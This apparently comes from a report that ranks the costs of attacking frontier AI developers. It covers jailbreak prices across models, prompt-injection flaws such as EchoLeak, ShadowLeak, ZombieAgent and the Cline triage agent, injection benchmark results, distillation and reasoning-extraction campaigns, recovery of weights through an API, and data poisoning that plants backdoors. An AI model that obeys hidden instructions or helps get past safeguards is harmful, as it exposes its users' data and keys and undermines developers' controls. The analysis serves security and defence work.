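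Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. UK AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on other subjects, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort each developer puts into its safeguards.

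### From $58 to more than $14,000

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the widest recent price comparison. In July 2026, the researchers ran the same attacks against four leading models. They combined known jailbreak techniques, first at random and then with guidance from experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

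| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expert guidance made attacks on the weaker models much more successful. About 6% of random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones.

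The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to spend more, though perhaps not much more for the weaker models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that some of the successful jailbreaks used material a person could find online in about 15 minutes.

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for this one method of searching. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, though these can be more powerful. The same model, GPT-5.6, did worse in UK AISI's tests before its launch. Penligent, a security company, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, some within hours. The institute's testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew things about the system that an ordinary attacker wouldn't. Seven hours of such work at $200 an hour would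 cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit. An insider who told an attacker how the safeguards work might therefore make a jailbreak much cheaper.

Developers spend far more than this looking for jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At a hypothetical price of $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost just over $1 million.

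Newer models seem to be harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a successful jailbreak of Astra would be more useful to an attacker. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can find unknown flaws in many such systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

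Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports similar progress. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards, which would cost almost $15,000 at $200 an hour. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers produced one by using a second, less capable model for the critical parts. Anthropic chose and paid the testers, but it also published the partial successes.

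An attacker whose request Claude refuses can try Grok, and if Grok is good enough for the job, the price of a jailbreak is closer to $58 than $14,000. An attacker can also wait for open-weight models to catch up. UK AISI put the best of them four to eight months behind the leading models in 2025, and found that their safeguards were cheap to remove. Making a model expensive to jailbreak therefore mainly protects capabilities that only the newest models have.

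### The narrow jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

A jailbreak can have serious consequences even if it gives an attacker very little. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

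Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method was of little use to an attacker because several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code to demonstrate a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that thousands of hours of testing before launch had produced no universal jailbreak.

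David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Amazon's method would probably rate very low. Anthropic benefits commercially from a scale like this, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes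 Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company had already rejected another person's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. But without an agreed scale, a cheap, narrow jailbreak can harm a developer as much as a dangerous one.

### Hidden instructions in deployed assistants

A prompt injection only has to make the model treat a stranger's instruction as if it came from the user. It doesn't have to overcome the safeguards against dangerous knowledge, because forwarding an email or opening a file is normally harmless.

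Security researchers have disclosed several such flaws in widely used assistants. Aim Labs found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. Radware found ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT.

| Flaw | What an attacker could reach | Did the user have to click on anything? | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (disclosed June 2025) | Emails, chats and files available to Copilot | No | About five months |
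| ShadowLeak (disclosed September 2025) | The user's Gmail inbox | No | About seven weeks |
| ZombieAgent (disclosed January 2026) | Email, files and code in services connected to ChatGPT | No | Less than 12 weeks |

In all three cases, the attacker could start by sending the user an email. The user didn't have to open it, but did have to use the assistant normally, for example by asking it to go through their inbox. With ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer's network monitoring wouldn't have detected it.

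ZombieAgent bypassed OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. It could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that would affect later conversations. A company can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting a particular piece of code. These attacks exploit the fact that the model receives instructions and information in the same form, so blocking one attack may leave others open.

None of the three disclosures reported real victims. Researchers found the flaws and kept them private until the companies fixed them. The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaws, because a victim might not have noticed anything unusual.

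An attack on Cline, which makes an AI programming assistant, affected real users. Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, where anyone could submit one. In January 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan warned the company that instructions hidden in a report could let an attacker steal the keys it used to publish its software. He got no answer and made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline quickly repaired the flaw but failed to cancel one of the exposed keys. On 17 February, someone used that key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software, which people downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours.

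That version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines without asking. It could just as easily have stolen their passwords. The attacker needed little more than a free GitHub account to reach Cline's agent, far less than TeamPCP needed to poison LiteLLM. As in the LiteLLM attack, a key that the company thought it had dealt with still worked.

### How often agents follow hidden instructions

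Gray Swan, a company that runs public hacking contests for AI models, has turned successful attacks from those contests into a standard test. The test uses 1,804 attacks in 37 situations where an agent writes code, uses online tools or operates a computer. Anthropic published these results in September 2026:

| Model | Chance of success with one attempt | With 10 attempts | With 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
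| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other frontier models tested | – | – | 24% to 53% |

Anthropic had an interest in publishing a comparison that its models win, although Gray Swan ran the tests. The test conditions also differed, because some Claude results include requests that Anthropic's classifiers passed to an older model. But the gap between 1% and at least 24% is probably too large for these differences to explain.

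Anthropic acknowledges that a fixed set of old attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan therefore also used an automated attacker that learns. It trained the attacker on 40 programming situations against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each situation against the newer ones, with and without an extra filter that looks for hidden instructions.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without the filter | With the filter | Situations where at least one attempt got past the filter |
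|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was the strongest Claude model on the fixed test but the weakest of these three against the trained attacker, where the less capable Sonnet 5 did much better. A deployer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the safest to use as an agent, or that a good score on one test will carry over to another.

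With the filter on, the attacker needed about 49 attempts per success against Fable 5.1 and more than 1,000 against Sonnet 5. These averages are misleading because the successes were concentrated in certain situations, and in others repeated attempts didn't help at all. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 98% of situations, but they did so in only 45%.

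A real attacker usually has a harder job, because they don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and 200 suspicious messages might attract attention. But as Anthropic points out, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that reads it and follows its instructions.

### Are hidden instructions the cheapest path against deployers?

There is a good argument that attacks through the model's input are the cheapest way to compromise a frontier AI deployment. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, bribe an employee or find a flaw in ordinary software. Training staff doesn't help, because the victim doesn't have to make a mistake. Security keys, which stopped the attackers at Cloudflare, don't help either, because the agent is already logged in as its user.

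Phishing is still a strong alternative. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 emails at three cents each, which is what the AI-written messages cost in the German trial. The 10% click rate also comes from that trial, but the other numbers here are invented.

| | Hidden instructions, few agents | Hidden instructions, everyone uses an agent | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
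| Read by an agent, or clicked by a person | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that succeed | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Successes | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost per success | $60 | $3 | $3 |

On these numbers, phishing is 20 times cheaper than hidden instructions while only one person in 20 has an agent reading their email, and the two cost the same once everyone has one. Better models could keep hidden instructions expensive, since a success rate of 0.1% would raise the cost tenfold. People who use the same assistant are also exposed to the same weaknesses, so a real campaign might compromise nearly all of the agents it reached or none of them.

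The cost per success also doesn't measure what a success is worth. In December 2023, a visitor got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The trick cost nothing, but the visitor didn't get the car, because the chatbot could only write replies. Cline's agent also read messages from strangers, but it ran where it could expose the keys to the company's software. An attacker used one of those keys to reach thousands of other people's computers.

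The claim therefore holds only for some deployers. An agent is worth attacking if it reads text from outsiders, can reach something valuable, and can send it out or act on it. Removing any one of these abilities greatly reduces what an attacker can gain, even if the model still follows hidden instructions just as often. Many deployers will be reluctant to do this, because an assistant that can read a customer's email, look up the account and issue a refund is much more useful than one that can only talk.

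Frontier developers also deploy AI agents to their own engineers. Hacktron had to take over an OpenAI employee's account to reach the company's internal code through a programming assistant. If a similar assistant followed instructions hidden in a bug report, an outsider who filed the report might reach the same code without taking over an account.

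## Copying or corrupting a model from outside

Jailbreaks and hidden instructions work only in the conversations they reach, but outsiders can also copy a model's abilities or corrupt the model itself without breaking into the developer's systems. They can train another model on its answers (distillation), calculate some of its weights from what its API returns, or plant documents where the developer will collect training data. So far, only distillation has become a large, well-documented problem for frontier developers.

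### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mainly to copy its skill at programming, using software tools and working through long tasks.

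Just Security reports that David Sacks had already made a similar accusation when DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, saying there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request usually looked harmless, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow skills. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern.

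Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace activity to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services. Outsiders can't easily check this, because most of the evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

The campaigns then grew. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that people linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies. The table combines the February figures with those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

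| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
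| SenseTime | – | No figure |

In July, DeepSeek made more than five times as many exchanges each day as Anthropic had attributed to it in total in the February report.

Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own software. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days.

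That practice exposed the customers' secrets to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic saw surveillance data from a Moonshot user it believes was linked to the Chinese military and, through DeepSeek, working passwords for a Russian government database.

A company can also get Claude's answers without sending any requests. SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. MiniMax, under another name, set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic thinks the reseller's purpose was to record customers' conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct campaigns.

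In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the accusations in a joint advisory that named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The US agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale.

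Some outsiders were more sceptical in February. According to TechInformed, Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence in Singapore, said the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry. Developers routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, noted that Anthropic had publicised the campaigns during a debate about selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic supports limits on those sales and cited the campaigns to argue for such limits, so it had a political reason to make the threat look serious.

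### The price of 16 million answers

The companies' spending isn't public, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated how much text Moonshot and MiniMax collected in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives a combined total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

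At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, this would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, or 10 to 25 cents per exchange. The total would be modest for a company that trains large models. It is more than the $1 million budget RAND assumes for a crime syndicate but well within the $10 million it assumes for a state-sponsored group.

The actual cost was probably lower. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Some resellers pay with stolen cards or use stolen API keys like those taken from OpenCode's customers, so other people pay for part of the copying.

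The companies also save computing power. US export controls have left Chinese developers with a large and growing shortage of it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Lambert points out that getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up.

The expected penalty is small. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that the three leading American developers considered the campaigns a violation of their terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Using a stolen card is a crime, but a company in China has little reason to fear an American court. Developers may ban its accounts, but the resellers quickly open new ones. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another.

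### What a copy keeps and what it loses

To distill a model, a developer collects questions and the model's answers, then adjusts a second model's weights until it finds those answers more likely. The training usually tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

Training error = −Σ log P(original model's answer | question)

*P* is the probability that the second model gives to the original model's answer, and the sum covers every exchange in the collection. The formula doesn't include the original model's weights. The second model has its own weights, may be a different size, and can give different answers to questions outside the collection.

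Anthropic says its experiments found that a distilled model picks up some general reasoning ability, which can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the collected outputs contain little about either subject. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

Much of a frontier model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Lambert explains that the model in training has to make these attempts itself, so another model's answers can't replace them. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing in this stage, and distillation does not remove the need for that computing.

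Training on a strong model's answers can even make a model worse. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often a smaller model than one would expect. He thinks distillation is most useful for introducing a model to a new subject, and that it has become less important overall as developers do more reinforcement learning.

He also says that developers have typically used around a million examples for the kind of training where distillation helps most. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are far more than that, so it probably used many of them for other work, such as grading answers and preparing data, or threw away the examples they produced.

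In February, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect but thought the other two companies' collections could meaningfully improve their models. He made that judgement before DeepSeek's far larger campaign in July.

### How close the copies come

Chinese models are now close to the American frontier, although distillation explains only part of this. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, compares the two countries' best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks.

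| Date | American lead, in points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |

In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. The best American score was about 142 in January 2025, about 17 months before Fable 5 came out. At that rate, the five-point gap represents about four months of progress.

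SCSP warns that distillation didn't necessarily cause the gap to narrow, because Chinese engineers have also made real advances. Interconnected, a blog about technology and China, argues that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback. It predicts that small independent labs would suffer most, since large companies have plenty of their own data.

The sources disagree about how much Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence. The agencies may have secret evidence, but their dates aren't always reliable. Their advisory says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September.

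Fable 5 may not have been an easy model to copy. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up when the model's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

### Hiding the reasoning

The most useful material for copying a model is its reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Frontier developers usually hide the full reasoning and show users a summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found models trained on exact reasoning did better at programming and defensive security tasks than models trained on summaries.

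In July 2026, a coordinated group began manipulating OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the group did not break any encryption, get into a database or gain direct access to users' stored conversations.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since made such attempts much less productive. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of one kind of extraction fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. That raises the number of attempts per success in the cost formula from about two to 500.

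Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

Both companies measured how much reasoning escaped, not how good the resulting copies were. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that most tests of such defences stop too early. When they gave distilled models further reinforcement learning, some defences that had seemed effective stopped working. After that training, data that anyone can easily get from current APIs improved a model's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. If that holds for the largest models,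 a 99% fall in stolen reasoning could reduce the quality of the copies by much less.

The defences also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic now limits how customers' software can change earlier parts of a conversation, though it acknowledges that such changes have legitimate uses. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, and customers may need to see it to stop the agent in time.

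### One layer of the weights

Distillation never reveals the original weights, but researchers once recovered some through an API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues copied the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Those models are now obsolete, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder after the researchers reported it.

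A language model's last layer turns its internal values into a score for every possible next token. The APIs revealed enough about those scores for the researchers to calculate the layer, apart from some mathematical ambiguity that the scores could not resolve. They also confirmed that the layer takes in 1,024 internal values in ada and 2,048 in babbage. They also determined this number for gpt-3.5-turbo, a more capable chat model, and estimated that copying its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

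A competitor could use such a number to guess a model's size. Assuming babbage chose from 50,000 tokens, the researchers recovered about 100 million weights from the layer, but they could not have run the model without the layers before it.

A few months later, another group imitated entire commercial models of a simpler kind, called embedding models. These turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) puts the cost of imitating OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models at less than $300. Cohere's was easier to imitate, probably because it was based on a public model similar to the one the researchers used for their copy. The researchers made their copies by distillation, which didn't recover the companies' weights.

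No public report describes anyone recovering all the weights of a frontier model through its API. RAND's experts gave a crime syndicate at most a 20% chance of doing so in 2024, and nothing public has so far shown that estimate to be too low. The companies distilling Claude wanted its answers and reasoning, which were much more useful to them than one layer of its weights.

### Poisoned training data

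Anyone who trains a model on other people's text risks using text that someone has deliberately altered. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to exploit this by subtly changing the answers their models give to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. Frontier developers are vulnerable too, because they train on vast amounts of text from the web.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated that an attacker could have altered 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public collections of images and captions, for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 items at about 0.15 cents each.

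The attack would have been this cheap because many collections were lists of web addresses. Developers downloaded whatever was at each address, so an attacker who controlled a page could change it after the list was published. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. They suggested defences for collections that copy websites at set times, such as making the timing unpredictable or waiting until moderators have had a chance to undo harmful edits.

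*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 altered documents were enough to poison every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

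The largest training set contained 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if a typical document had 1,000 tokens (an invented figure). An attacker who needed 0.01% of them would have to plant 26,000 documents, about a hundred times as many as the study found necessary.

The main experiments planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. In this case, the model produced gibberish, which could disrupt a product but would not give the attacker the user's data or let them direct the model's actions.

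An attacker who wanted more control over a deployed frontier model would face further problems. The documents would have to get past the developer's filters, the backdoor would have to survive months of later training, and someone would have to get the phrase into the model's input. The attacker couldn't test the result until the developer released the model. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and a backdoor that makes a model do something useful for the attacker may be harder to plant than one that makes it produce gibberish.

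Writing 250 documents costs very little, but nobody has published the probability that they would produce a useful backdoor in a frontier model, so the expected cost per success is unknown. The $60 in the 2023 study is only the price of altering data.

In smaller experiments, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found the same pattern during fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of examples. Poisoning data through a supplier may be more reliable than doing so through the web, because a bribed contractor or an intruder at a data supplier like Mercor might be able to put altered examples directly into a developer's order without guessing which web pages the developer will collect.

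## The attack paths ranked by cost

Most of the cheap attacks on record started from something the attacker already had or could get for free, such as a login, an exposed key or the ability to send text to a model. Stealing a frontier model's weights is at the other extreme and has no known price. How the attacks in between rank depends on the attacker's goal.

### The cases side by side

"Unknown" in this table means that nobody has published a figure.

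| Path and case | Goal reached | Money | Time | Skill | Access needed first | Risk to the attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's login (Mythos) | Use of a restricted model | None reported | Launch day, plus unknown preparation | Low | A login at a supplier | Lost job, prosecution | Good for the access, one unnamed source for the method |
| Employee theft (Ding, Google) | Know-how | None | 11 months | Low | A job at the company | High: just under a year in prison | Very strong: court records |
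| Bribed support staff (Coinbase) | Customer data | Unknown; a lawsuit alleges $200 per photograph | Over four months | Low | Contact with staff | A $20 million reward for their arrest and conviction | Strong for the theft, weak for the price; not an AI company |
| Deceptive text messages (Mixpanel) | Customers' contact details | Unknown | About a day | Probably low | Phone numbers | Unknown | Strong for the theft, thin on the method |
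| Key on an open machine (METR) | Free use of public models | Unknown | Three weeks of use | Unknown | None | Unknown | Strong: the victim's own account |
| Keys stored by a supplier (OpenCode) | Free use of public models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fair: users reported the losses |
| Poisoned package (LiteLLM, March) | Passwords and keys, then Mercor's data | Unknown | About four weeks | High | A token that still worked | Two men charged | Strong for the package, weaker for Mercor |
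| Poisoned package (LiteLLM, October) | Users' keys | Unknown | 11 days | Unknown | A key left in public code | Unknown | Good: LiteLLM's own account |
| Software flaws and AI agents (Hacktron, OpenAI) | A way into internal code | Under $3,000 for AI | Under three days | High | None | Very low | Strong: OpenAI fixed its fault and paid a bounty |
| Software flaws and AI agents (Cathedral, Anthropic) | Business records and messages | Unknown | Under 12 hours, after days of failure | High | None | Low | Good for the access, disputed on its importance |
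| Jailbreaks (FAR.AI's tests) | Forbidden answers | $58 to more than $14,000 | Minutes to many hours | Low to high | An account | Low | Strong: counts failures too |
| Hidden instructions (Cline) | Keys for publishing software | Almost none | Unknown | Moderate | A free GitHub account | Unknown | Good, but nobody has identified the attacker |
| Distillation (Moonshot and MiniMax) | Some of Claude's skills | Roughly $1.5 million to $4 million | Unknown | High | Accounts from resellers | Low in China | Good, though mostly from Anthropic's logs |
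| Calculating weights through an API (ada and babbage) | One layer of two small models | Under $20 | Unknown | Very high | An account | Very low | Strong but obsolete |
| Poisoned training data | None shown on a frontier model | $60 to alter a public dataset | Unknown | High | Control of web pages | Unknown | Experiments only |
| Theft of frontier weights | No public case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

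Half the rows have no reliable price. Criminals don't publish what they spend, so the dollar figures come from researchers, outside estimates and one lawsuit. The figures are most reliable for attacks that researchers can carry out legally, such as jailbreaks, and least reliable for theft and bribery.

### Price bands

These bands count cash and expert work, valued at $200 an hour, but leave out the expected penalty.

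| Band | Paths |
|---|---|
| Almost free (up to a few hundred dollars) | Misusing access the attacker already has; using an exposed key; phishing staff who have no hardware security keys; hiding instructions where an agent will read them; jailbreaking a weakly protected model |
| Thousands | Bribing a contractor or support worker; jailbreaking a better-protected model with expert help |
| Tens of thousands to about $100,000 | Finding a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models without inside knowledge; breaking in with AI agents and hired experts |
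| Far more | Bribing a well-paid researcher; poisoning a package to reach one chosen company; distilling a frontier model on a large scale |
| Unknown | Copying a frontier model's weights; planting a useful backdoor in one |

The Mythos login cost the Discord group nothing because a member already had it. An outsider might have to pay a bribe of roughly $3,000 to $15,000, which would put this path one cost band higher for most attackers.

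Phishing is in the lowest cost band because messages cost little to send. This ranking assumes that a stolen password is enough to log in, which was not the case at Cloudflare.

Poisoned packages are harder to rank because they are cheap per victim for criminals who will accept any victim, but expensive for someone who wants one particular company's secrets. Even so, the person who attacked LiteLLM in October may have spent very little on the whole operation.

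Including the expected penalty changes the ranking for attackers the police can reach. In the invented example of bribed contractors, the expected penalty was $40,000, enough to raise the cost of bribery from thousands of dollars to tens of thousands. Jailbreaking would probably keep its place in the ranking, because most people who try it risk little more than losing an account.

### The order for each goal

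| Goal | Cheapest known path | Next cheapest | More expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers | Jailbreak the least protected model that can do the job | Wait for an open-weight model and remove its safeguards | Jailbreak the best-protected model |
| Data an agent can reach | Hide instructions in something it reads | Phish its user | Break into the deployer |
| Free use of a public model | Find an exposed API key | Phish a customer who has a key | Break into a company that stores keys |
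| Use of a restricted model | Use or borrow a contractor's login | Bribe a contractor | Break into a testing firm |
| Customer data | Phish a supplier's staff | Bribe a support worker | Attack the developer's software |
| Internal documents and know-how | Copy them as an employee or contractor | Phish or bribe someone at a supplier | Attack the developer's software |
| Source code | Copy it as an employee | Take over an engineer's account with AI agents | Poison a package that engineers install |
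| A model's skills | Distil it | No cheaper path known | – |
| The weights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Direct attacks on the model are cheapest for the first two goals. Someone who wants forbidden answers has no reason to bribe anyone if a weakly protected model is capable enough. A stolen API key wouldn't help much, because the model's safeguards apply to whoever uses the key.

The case for ranking hidden instructions first is weaker. When all the victims have an agent reading their email, phishing and hidden instructions may cost about the same, and hidden instructions rank first only because they don't require the user to make a mistake. If a deployer's agent resists hidden instructions well, phishing could be cheaper.

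Attackers seeking internal data, code or restricted models can get them more cheaply through people, suppliers and keys than through jailbreaks. A jailbreak can't make a public chatbot reveal a salary list or training method that nobody gave it, and an outsider can't jailbreak a restricted model without first getting access to it. In these cases, the attacker needs an account with the right permissions, and contractors and suppliers already have many such accounts.

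The estimate in the source code row is the least certain. The best public evidence of a cheap path is Hacktron's break-in, which relied on experts with rare skills. An employee could presumably copy code as easily as Ding copied documents. Hidden instructions could become cheaper than either method if developers' programming assistants read text written by strangers.

An attack in one row can also make an attack in another possible. The LiteLLM attack produced passwords and keys, someone used stolen credentials to enter Mercor, and data from Mercor reportedly helped the Discord group guess where to find Mythos. Three separate groups may have been involved, and each started with something an earlier theft had made available. The cheapest path to a restricted model may therefore begin with the theft of something that looks much less valuable.

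### No public theft of a leading model's weights

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly reported the theft of a leading closed model's weights from the company that trained it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from outsiders who already had a copy, and Google didn't say that any of the models extortion groups stole came from a frontier developer.

Stealing the weights may be difficult, or unattractive to criminals who would struggle to make money from them. Or a theft may have happened without anyone noticing or announcing it, since states are the attackers most likely to want the weights and keep quiet.

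Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before. This increase is a reason not to be reassured by the lack of public cases, though it doesn't mean that any of these groups went after model weights.

### What the break-in statistics show

Attackers usually take the cheapest path available to them, so statistics on how break-ins begin offer a rough check on the ranking. However, most of the victims are ordinary organisations, and each company that publishes these statistics counts differently.

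The US telecommunications company Verizon has the broadest data. Its annual breach report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The data comes from police forces, security companies and national response teams, and includes incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

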